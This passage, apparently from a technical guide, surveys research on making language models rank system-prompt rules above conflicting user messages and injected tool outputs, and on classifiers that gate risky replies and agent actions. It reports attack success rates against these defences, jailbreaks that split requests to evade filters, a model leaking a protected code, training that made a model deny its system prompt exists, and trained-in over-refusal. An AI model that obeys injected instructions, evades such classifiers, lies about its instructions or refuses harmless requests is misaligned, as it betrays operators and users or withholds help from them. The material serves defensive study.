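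The models generally failed more often as more exchanges separated the two conflicting instructions, especially on formatting. With no exchanges in between, Qwen mostly identified both instructions but ranked them wrongly. As the distance grew, its reasoning increasingly left out the system prompt's instruction. Gemma showed the same shift but failed fairly rarely. On safety, Qwen still failed mainly by ranking the instructions wrongly, while most of Sonnet 4.6's failures came after correct reasoning. In one safety example, a model noted that its reply must not contain a secret code, then included the code when describing its instructions to the user.

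The written reasoning may omit things that influenced the answer, so these counts are approximate. The scoring also overcounts identification failures, because it includes cases where the model mentions both instructions but misses the conflict, which the paper defines as resolution failures.

Distance matters for dynamic system prompts. Even when the software has just inserted the medication rule at the top of the prompt, the whole conversation separates it from the newest message. A reminder beside that message should prevent some identification failures, but it would help less when the model identifies the rule and gives it the wrong priority.

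### Having the model check itself

In a separate test, Gemma's system prompt told it to answer only in English, and the user later asked for a reply in French. Gemma kept to English 61.7 per cent of the time when the request came after one harmless exchange, and never when it came after eight. But when researchers asked Gemma whether the request conflicted with a higher-ranking instruction, it almost always answered correctly, even in the longer conversations.

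Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build two checks. The input check runs the same model a second time, in parallel with the reply, only to determine whether the newest message conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction. If it does, the software discards the reply, adds a warning after the message and generates a new one. The output check prompts the model to judge whether its draft breaks a higher-ranking instruction and, if so, to revise it.

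The output check reduced formatting failures by 81 to 99 per cent across Gemma, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The input check also helped a lot, but so did a fixed reminder of the hierarchy after the user's message, which needs no detection. The safety results were mixed. The fixed reminder could make Sonnet 4.6 worse, and the output check often accepted refusals that quoted the protected phrase.

The improvement was smaller against attackers who adapted. Gemma wrote up to eight attacks on each of 160 tasks and saw the result of each attempt. For GPT-5.3, the input check reduced successful attacks by 45 per cent and the output check by 30 per cent. Nearly all the attacks that beat the input check had triggered it, so the model broke the rule despite a correct warning, and better detection would hardly have helped. Huang and colleagues called the risk of this failure β, and it is evidently not negligible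 under attack.

The input check is a classifier that adds a note to the prompt, so false alarms matter here too. The table shows its results on the formatting tasks. The false alarms come from requests compatible with the system prompt.

| Model | Conflicts detected | False warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.3 | 99.4% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.2% | 12.2% |

If one message in 50 conflicts with the system prompt, about 90 per cent of Gemma's warnings are correct, compared with 46 per cent of GPT-5.3's and 14 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's. A false warning may do little harm if there is nothing for the model to ignore, but it could make the model dismiss a legitimate request.

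The checks barely affected Gemma's performance on compatible tasks. It passed 98.4 per cent without a check, 97.9 per cent with the input check and 98.3 per cent with the output check. The main drawback was slower responses. The median response time on compatible requests rose by 17 per cent with the input check and 48 per cent with the output check. Both checks also reduced the success rate of attacks hidden in tool outputs from 3.69 per cent to zero on Gemma.

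### Training on aligned and conflicting requests

Training can directly address the weakness that the checks compensate for. Wallace and colleagues created separate training examples for aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned ones, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces at different levels of the hierarchy, and the model learned to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned ones, the model learned to answer as if the lower-ranking instruction weren't there, or to refuse if ignoring it left nothing sensible to do.

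They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a version trained similarly but without the hierarchy examples. They report that robustness improved by up to 63 per cent, and by up to 34 per cent on types of attack they had left out of training. The tests covered both user messages and instructions in outside content. General ability stayed about the same, but the model more often refused harmless questions about its system prompt and harmless messages that looked like attacks.

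Training a model to act as if text weren't there can also make it dishonest. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to respond to requests for the system prompt by pretending it didn't exist. In their example, the model claims that the user's message is the first in the chat. We don't know whether similar training contributed to Claude's denial of its ethics reminder, but such training is another reason to distrust a model's account of its own instructions.

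Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built their training data from 1,850 real system prompts, which they took from public collections of custom assistants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about ten user messages for each prompt, half of them in conflict with it, and GPT-4o answered them. For about 10,000 examples, the researchers added a worse answer from a weaker model and trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

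Training the models to imitate good answers improved them modestly, and DPO then improved them a lot on some tests. After both, Llama 3.1 8B followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on every test, although OpenAI had trained GPT-4o mini on the hierarchy. Most of these tests used user messages. On a set of easy tool-use tasks with injected instructions, attacks succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time before training, 0.9 per cent after imitation and never after DPO. The share of user tasks completed was 24.9 per cent before training, 31.8 per cent after imitation and 28.2 per cent after DPO. The margins of error overlap, so training probably did not reduce usefulness here, but it may not have increased it either.

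Mu and colleagues also tested conditional rules without conflicting instructions. They added 1 to 20 rules to the prompt of a text adventure, each requiring certain text under a certain condition. The pass rates of all five models they tested, including two reasoning models, fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. The real prompts in their collection averaged 5.1 rules. The decline supports the earlier advice to have code leave inactive rules out of the prompt.

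### Rewarding the model for ranking instructions

Most of these models learned to give the right answer without first working out which instruction ranked higher. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained models to work out the ranking in their reasoning. They used 7,192 tasks, each with a checkable constraint in the system prompt, such as a required number of highlighted sections. In half of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the user's request to conflict with the constraint while keeping the request's main purpose. The model being trained reasoned about both prompts before answering, and a program rewarded answers that met the system prompt's constraint.

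During training, the system prompt also included a hint to think about how the two prompts related and to give the system prompt precedence in a conflict. The table shows the scores on IHEval's conflicts, in per cent. The first three columns are for the models before this training.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and hint | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 16.5 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 38.3 |
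| Qwen3 4B | 18.2 | 32.1 | 34.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25.1 | 34.8 | 46.5 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 29.1 | 40.7 | 47.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 42.9 | 71.1 | 91.0 | 92.5 |

The smaller models needed the training, but the newest and largest got almost all of the improvement from reasoning and the hint. An operator can add a hint like this to any system prompt.

These scores include IHEval's conflicts with tool outputs, although the training used only conflicts between system and user. Training on single messages also improved results in longer conversations, raising Qwen3 8B's score on IHEval's multi-turn conflicts from 40.6 per cent with the hint to 84.5 per cent.

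The training barely reduced general ability. Qwen3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 80.9 to 80.6 per cent, and its score on a mathematics test rose slightly. When Zheng and colleagues instead trained it to imitate correct reasoning from a larger model, it did about as well on conflicts (65.3 per cent), but its MMLU score dropped to 67.9. Reasoning during training also helped. Without it, the model scored 45.3 per cent on conflicts and lost 32 points on tasks with no conflict.

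With safety rules in the system prompt, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against Qwen3 8B fell from 64.1 to 41.3 per cent, while the share of harmless requests that it didn't answer rose from 0.8 to 2.4 per cent. If every request that didn't succeed counts as a refusal, *d*′ rose only from about 2.05 to 2.20, while the criterion fell from 1.38 to 0.88, so most of the change looks like a greater tendency to refuse requests of both kinds. The estimate is rough because the model left so few harmless requests unanswered.

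Phi-4-mini showed the opposite problem in a game where the system prompt grants access only to users with the right code. After training, attackers got in 57.9 per cent of the time, up from 39.5. But the model's success rate with users who had the right code also rose, from 33.3 to 71.7 per cent. Part of its earlier resistance to attackers probably came from a general failure to grant access.

### IH-Challenge and its guard against over-refusal

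*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of training tasks that OpenAI's researchers designed to prevent this kind of false success. Each task has a simple high-ranking rule, a program that checks whether the model followed it, and an empty slot for a lower-ranking message. During training, an attacker model fills the slot after trying several versions of the message on the model in its current state. The rules are easy to follow, so a failure most likely comes from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task. Some tasks require a certain word or a disclaimer, much like requiring a referral to a pharmacist.

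They define correct behaviour by narrowing down the set of acceptable replies. Let *B* be the replies that higher-ranking roles allow and *C* the replies that satisfy the next role's instructions. The new set is

*B* ∩ *C* if the two sets overlap; otherwise *B*.

Taken literally, this formula discards all of a role's instructions if any one of them conflicts. If a user wants an answer in Polish without the referral, no acceptable reply satisfies her, so the formula drops her choice of language too. An operator who writes a test from the formula should apply it to each instruction separately, so that the right answer is in Polish and includes the referral.

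A model could do well on many of these tasks simply by refusing whenever it sees a password. To prevent this, one group of tasks contains harmless requests written to look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system prompt says isn't confidential. Refusing them counts as a failure. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini with and without this group, with these average scores in per cent:

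| | With the guard | Without the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to conflicts | 94.1 | 95.7 |
| Permitted requests handled correctly | 95.0 | 83.1 |
| Safety | 95.7 | 97.4 |
| Helpfulness on safety-related requests | 77.3 | 61.3 |

Without the guard, the model scored slightly higher on robustness and safety but was much less useful.

With the guard, average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. It rose from 84 to 95 per cent on general conflicts between system and user messages, and from 44 to 100 per cent on OpenAI's internal test of instructions hidden in tool outputs. Performance on difficult science questions didn't change, but the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 on realistic chat questions fell from 71 to 66 per cent, and a score for users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

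Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models and offered bounties for success. The attackers got the original model to break its rule in 36.2 per cent of tasks and the trained model in 11.7 per cent. The trained model failed in 0.4 per cent of attempts, but the attackers made an average of 52 attempts per task.

The guard addresses requests that the system prompt permits. None of the listed task types includes a user correcting a classifier's mistake, so the training may not teach a model to distinguish a gardener's correction from an attempt to remove the medication rule.

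### Marking rank in every layer

These training methods don't change the model's architecture, so the model still has to infer a token's rank from its surroundings. Wu's and Zverev's groups instead change each token's vector according to its role when it enters the model. Mu and colleagues tested Wu's version on four open models. It tended to help a little but sometimes made results worse, and had no clear benefit on tests full of hostile user messages.

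A signal that the model receives only at the start might weaken as it passes through dozens of layers. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore add it again in every layer. If **x** is the vector for a token in layer *j* and *k* is the token's rank, the model computes

**x**′ = **x** + **s**ⱼ[*k*],

where **s**ⱼ[*k*] is a vector that the model learns for that layer and rank. For Llama 3.1 8B with three ranks, this takes about 400,000 additional parameters, or 0.005 per cent of the total.

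The researchers compared this design with special markers and a role vector added only at the input. All the models had the same DPO training. Simple handwritten attacks almost never worked on any of them, so they used a stronger attack that requires access to the model's weights. The table shows this stronger attack's success rate in per cent.

| Model | Special markers | Vector at the input | Vector in every layer |
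|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The paper claims that attacks succeeded between 1.6 and 9.2 times less often than with the next best design, but the last row gives a factor of only 1.4. Usefulness in ordinary tasks generally didn't fall much. The main exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which lost 4.2 per cent when trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO.

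However, system and user instructions had the same rank in these experiments. The attacks came only from injected data, so the results don't show whether the design would stop a user from overriding a system prompt. In principle, the system prompt and a classifier's note could each have their own rank. A user could then imitate the note's wording but not its rank, because the software assigns the rank.

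### Strengthening the system prompt at inference

It is also possible to change the balance between two instructions without any training. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, do this inside the model's attention heads, the components that collect information from earlier tokens. The output of a head is a weighted sum,

**o** = Σ αₜ **v**ₜ,

where αₜ is the attention the head pays to token *t* and **v**ₜ is the information it takes from that token. The method, V-Steer, works as follows:

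1. The model processes the prompt once and predicts the first token of its reply.
2. The software calculates how much the system's instruction and the conflicting user instruction each contributed to that prediction through each head.
3. In heads where the user's instruction contributed more, it multiplies **v**ₜ by a number above 1 for the system's instruction and by a number below 1 for the user's.
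4. The model writes the reply with the changed values.

Suppose an attention head gives a total attention of 0.2 to the system's instruction and 0.6 to the user's. If the software doubles the first and halves the second, their effective weights become 0.4 and 0.3, so the system's instruction has more influence.

Zeng and colleagues tested V-Steer on the formatting conflicts from Geng and colleagues. On the short prompts, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 6.8 to 83.5 per cent, Qwen 2.5 7B from 10.1 to 74.2 and Llama 3.1 70B from 14.2 to 83.2. They report that V-Steer equalled or beat the best trained models at three of four model sizes on a broader set of hierarchy tests.

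Replies take hardly any longer to generate, because the software changes the stored values only once. Changing the attention weights instead can make generation up to 2.4 times slower. But weakening part of a user's message could make the reply less useful if that part contains something the model needs for its answer.

The software also has to identify the conflicting passages. When a simple rule located them, V-Steer did about as well as before in most settings, but Llama 3.1 8B's score on one set of longer prompts fell from 79.2 to 49.0 per cent. The health assistant's software can locate the medication rule because it inserted that rule, but it would still have to find where, if anywhere, the user asks the model to drop the referral.

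V-Steer strengthens whichever passage the software selects, whatever its rank. Zeng and colleagues showed this with prompts in which a chief executive and an intern give contradictory instructions. When they strengthened the intern's instruction, Llama 3.1 8B followed only the chief executive's in 14.9 per cent of cases, down from 42.1 per cent. If a classifier's label is wrong, strengthening the rule that label triggers would therefore make the model more likely to act on the mistake.

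Mu and colleagues had more success with classifier-free guidance than with an earlier method that increased attention to the system prompt. Classifier-free guidance compares the model's predictions with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. It helped the standard Llama 3.1 8B on all their tests but offered little or no improvement once they had trained the model with DPO.

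### What an operator can use through an API

Most of these remedies need access that an operator doesn't have if she rents a model from another company.

| Remedy | Access needed | Conflicts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hint to reason about rank | API | User messages, tool outputs |
| Fixed reminder after the user's message | API that accepts system messages there | User messages |
| Self-checks | API | User messages, tool outputs |
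| Training on conflicts | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | User messages, tool outputs |
| Rank vector in every layer | Weights and a changed architecture | Injected data only |
| V-Steer | Weights and control of the running model | User messages |

She can still benefit from training by choosing a model whose developer has already trained it to follow the hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues found that their training worked far better than a system prompt that only explained the hierarchy. Adding the explanation to the trained model's system prompt sometimes helped a little more.

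A remedy that helps one model can be useless or harmful for another. Before GPT-5 mini was trained on the hierarchy, Guo and colleagues improved its robustness by repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the user's message, which slightly reduced capability. After the training, such additions improved robustness little and reduced capability more, and some made both worse. Self-checking, by contrast, worked better on newer models. Mu and colleagues got mixed results when they had Llama 3 edit its own answers, while the output check worked well on formatting for the 2026 models that Kariyappa and Suh tested.

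It makes sense to start with a well-trained model, switch on reasoning and add the hint, because these steps take the least effort. The operator can then add a reminder or a self-check if her own tests still show failures, and rerun the tests without that addition whenever she changes models.

The hint could also make the model treat a user's correction of a wrong label as a conflict. The hint should therefore have the model decide whether the rule applies before deciding which instruction ranks higher.

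## Combining injected instructions with enforcement outside the prompt

Even a well-trained model with a reminder beside the newest message will sometimes fail to follow an injected rule, so the operator can partly enforce important rules in software outside the model. Suppose the health assistant can cancel appointments. An instruction never to cancel another patient's appointment makes such a cancellation unlikely, and the operator can add a permission check that compares the appointment's owner with the logged-in user. Barring bugs, the check prevents the cancellation whatever the model decides.

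Anthropic draws this distinction in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. The program enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt only affect what Claude tries to do. But code enforces a rule exactly as written, which may not be what its writer meant. A rule against commands that begin with "git push" doesn't match the same command with an option between the two words, so Anthropic warns against treating such a rule as a security boundary. Similarly, a filter that searches the health assistant's replies for "pharmacist" would accept "you don't need to ask a pharmacist".

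A filter that depends on a classifier also inherits its false alarms and misses.

### Multiplying the three steps

The earlier formula for handling a dose question as intended multiplied detection, rule-following and resistance to pressure, with an invented 0.9 for each. For detection we can now borrow 0.86, GuardAdvisor's accuracy on harmful messages in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The other two values here are assumptions, 0.95 for rule-following and 0.90 for resistance:

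0.86 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.74.

If the software appends the referral itself whenever the label is active, the last two factors no longer matter for the referral, and the result rises to 0.86. It can't rise further, because the software relies on the same label. A check that examines every reply, labelled or not, could also catch some dose questions the classifier missed.

The multiplication is exact if the operator measures each factor only on messages that passed the earlier steps. If she takes the three numbers from separate tests, she is assuming the failures are independent. They probably aren't. A long conversation, for example, can weaken both the classifier and the language model, and someone can write a single message to disguise the topic, obscure the rule and argue against it.

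In this invented example, one message in ten is crafted, and the averages match the values above.

| | Detection | Rule-following | Resistance | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Crafted messages | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The true average is slightly better than 0.74 because the failures occur on the same messages. But the system handles only one crafted message in ten as intended, so 0.74 is almost useless as a measure of its protection against attackers.

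### Keeping the second safeguard independent

A backup safeguard helps less when it fails on the same messages as the first. If two filters each miss 14 per cent of harmful messages, about 2 per cent will get past both if their errors are independent, but 14 per cent will if both filters miss the same messages.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that combines an injected warning with a hard block. When a web page or other tool output seems to contain an attempt to hijack the agent, a probe adds a warning to Claude's context. Separately, a classifier checks risky actions before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not Claude's explanations or the tool outputs, so text that misled Claude can't mislead the classifier directly. But this also means the classifier sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail,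 such as the number of a job it wants to delete.

The classifier first makes a quick decision, and reasons at length only about actions that this first stage flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through. The 17 per cent is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to.

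When the classifier blocks an action, the software sends Claude the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. The instruction helps Claude continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system stops and asks the user.

Asking a person to approve each command isn't necessarily safer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89 per cent. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work.

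### Three bands of score

An operator can combine injected instructions with blocking by leaving the prompt unchanged when the classifier score is low, injecting an instruction when it is moderate, and blocking when it is high. Questions about doses need only the first two bands, because answering them is part of the assistant's purpose. If the operator adds a category for requests to help forge a prescription, that category could use the blocking band as well.

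Let *p* be the calibrated probability that a message is such a request. The costs below are invented, with one needlessly guarded answer as the unit:

- *M* = 20 for answering a forgery request without the rule
- *a* = 1 for a needlessly guarded answer
- *b* = 9 for a needless refusal.

The injected rule prevents a share *s* of the harm. With the assumed values for rule-following and resistance, *s* is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, which leaves a cost of 2.9 out of 20. The expected costs are

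- no change: *pM* = 20*p*
- injected instruction: *p*(1 − *s*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*a* = 2.9*p* + (1 − *p*)
- block: (1 − *p*)*b* = 9(1 − *p*).

As with the single threshold derived earlier, each band begins where its action becomes the cheapest:

- inject from *p* = *a* / (*a* + *sM*) = 1/18.1, or about 0.06
- block from *p* = (*b* − *a*) / [(*b* − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*M*] = 8/10.9, or about 0.73.

Three example scores show how much the choice matters:

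| Probability | No change | Injected instruction | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.04 | 8.82 |
| 0.30 | 6.00 | 1.57 | 6.30 |
| 0.90 | 18.00 | 2.71 | 0.90 |

The middle band exists only if *s* is greater than *a*/*b*, which is 1/9 here. So an instruction can be fairly unreliable and still be worth using if a needless refusal is much worse than a needlessly guarded answer.

Blocking should begin at a lower score when the rule is less effective. If rule-following and resistance fall to 0.68 and 0.45, the values for crafted messages, *s* drops to 0.31 and blocking should begin at 0.37. This lower threshold helps only partly against attackers, because the classifier may also score a crafted message too low. Severity has an even larger effect. With the original *s* and a harm of 1,000 units, blocking should begin at about 0.05.

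### Why the boundary is the worst place

Without the middle band, the operator in this example would switch from no change to blocking at a probability of 0.31, where the expected loss peaks at 6.2. With the middle band, the expected loss peaks at 2.4, where blocking begins.

Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, prove the general version for a filter that either shows a reply or replaces it with a refusal. The filter gives less safe replies higher scores. They assume that showing a reply never becomes more useful as the score rises, that refusing never becomes less useful, and that the two are equally useful at the filter's threshold. The whole system is then least useful at the threshold, where neither showing the reply nor refusing is very useful.

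They conclude that training a model merely to avoid the filter is a mistake, because it can push replies to just below the threshold. Their method, Boundary Guidance, rewards distance from the threshold in either direction:

*R* = *u* + |*t* − 0.5|,

where *u* is a usefulness score from another model and *t* is Llama Guard 2's probability that the reply is unsafe. They trained four models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them crafted attacks. GPT-4.1 then rated what users would receive after filtering, from 1 to 4 for helpfulness and from 0 to 3 for harmfulness.

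| Model | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Compared with the untrained models, every trained model was less harmful. The changes in helpfulness were small and statistically significant only for Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma. Ball and Haupt didn't train a model in the ordinary way to avoid the filter, so the results don't show that avoiding the boundary works better.

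The helpfulness results also depend on the judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated four models trained on the distance term alone, three had become less helpful. The smallest of these models refused almost everything. Helpfulness also fell with a weaker filter, from 2.99 to 2.10 for Qwen2.5 7B when ShieldGemma 2B replaced Llama Guard 2.

Another variant rewarded plainly unsafe replies to unsafe prompts, on the theory that the filter would catch them more easily. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models because the filter still let some of these replies through. An operator shouldn't make a model less careful just because a filter checks its replies.

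### A cascade instead of a single gate

A gating system can also send doubtful cases to a better classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in two stages:

1. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the language model's internal activations, monitors every exchange as the model writes. It costs very little because the model has already computed the activations.
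2. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the user's message and the reply together. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

The researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring real messages without acting on the result. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the refusal rate was 0.05 per cent. A hard gate at the probe's threshold would have refused about 550 of every 10,000 exchanges instead of five.

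Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1 per cent to computation, compared with 23.7 per cent for the first generation. It also reports that refusals fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent of traffic. The drop is only about a third when measured against the version of the older design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, which refused 0.073 per cent, so the large reduction in added computation is the clearer advance.

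In about 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious weakness, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. At the older system's rate of 13 in 695,000 attempts, they would have found about four. This suggests an improvement, but the counts are so small that the difference could be luck.

The older system judged messages and replies separately, which left it open to attacks that split a request into harmless-looking pieces or disguised the answer. Such attacks can also make the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. One reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 per cent, and another reduced it to 49 per cent.

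The probe and the larger classifier also worked better together than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's and classifier's scores on attacks were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, so each could correct some of the other's errors. But the larger classifier runs only on exchanges that the probe escalates, so the probe's threshold has to be low.

An operator without access to the model's activations can build a cascade from a small classifier and a larger one. In the three-band policy, the larger classifier could examine messages in the middle band, and the software could inject the instruction only when its result was still uncertain.

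### Tuning prompts and filters together

The formula for the blocking threshold includes *s*, the share of harm that the injected rule prevents. If the operator improves the rule's wording, the best threshold rises, so it makes sense to choose the wording and the threshold together.

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tried this with Mistral 7B, a small open model. The system prompt could include any of four safety passages, two against crafted inputs and two against malware. The filter had three settings: off, replacing replies that scored at least 0.5 for harm, and replacing only those that scored at least 0.8. Abdulkadir calls the 0.8 setting "strict", although it blocks fewer replies than the 0.5 setting. This gives 16 × 3 = 48 configurations, each tested on 50 malware requests, 50 crafted inputs and 50 harmless requests. The table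 shows the percentage of final replies that the classifier judged harmful.

| | Malware requests | Crafted inputs | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 48 | 98 | 42 |
| All four passages | 50 | 96 | 32 |
| Filter at 0.5 | 44 | 90 | 22 |
| All four passages and filter at 0.5 | 40 | 90 | 22 |

These figures are hard to interpret because the same classifier filtered the replies and judged the results. The filter had already replaced every reply that scored 0.5 or more with a refusal. If the study also counted replies as harmful at 0.5 or above, the remaining "successful" attacks must be refusals that the classifier flagged, presumably because it read the attack along with the reply. The 90 per cent figure for crafted inputs would then be very weak evidence about the safeguards.

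The samples are also too small to rank the configurations. The difference between 44 and 40 per cent is two requests out of 50, and the best of 48 configurations will look good partly by luck.

Abdulkadir then used Optuna, a program that picks the next configuration to try from earlier results. Optuna tried 24 configurations on ten prompts from each set, and Abdulkadir retested the best five on all 50. The search found configurations about as good as the best from the full test, in roughly an eighth of the time. Including the retests, it used 490 prompts per set instead of 2,400. However, it isn't difficult to find a configuration that scores about as well as the best when the noise is this large.

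The health assistant's operator could search over a rule's wording and both of its thresholds in the same way, to minimise the expected costs from the three-band policy. People, or at least a different model, should judge the replies. She should then test the winning configuration on messages not used in the search, including crafted inputs and long conversations, since Abdulkadir's tests were all single-turn.
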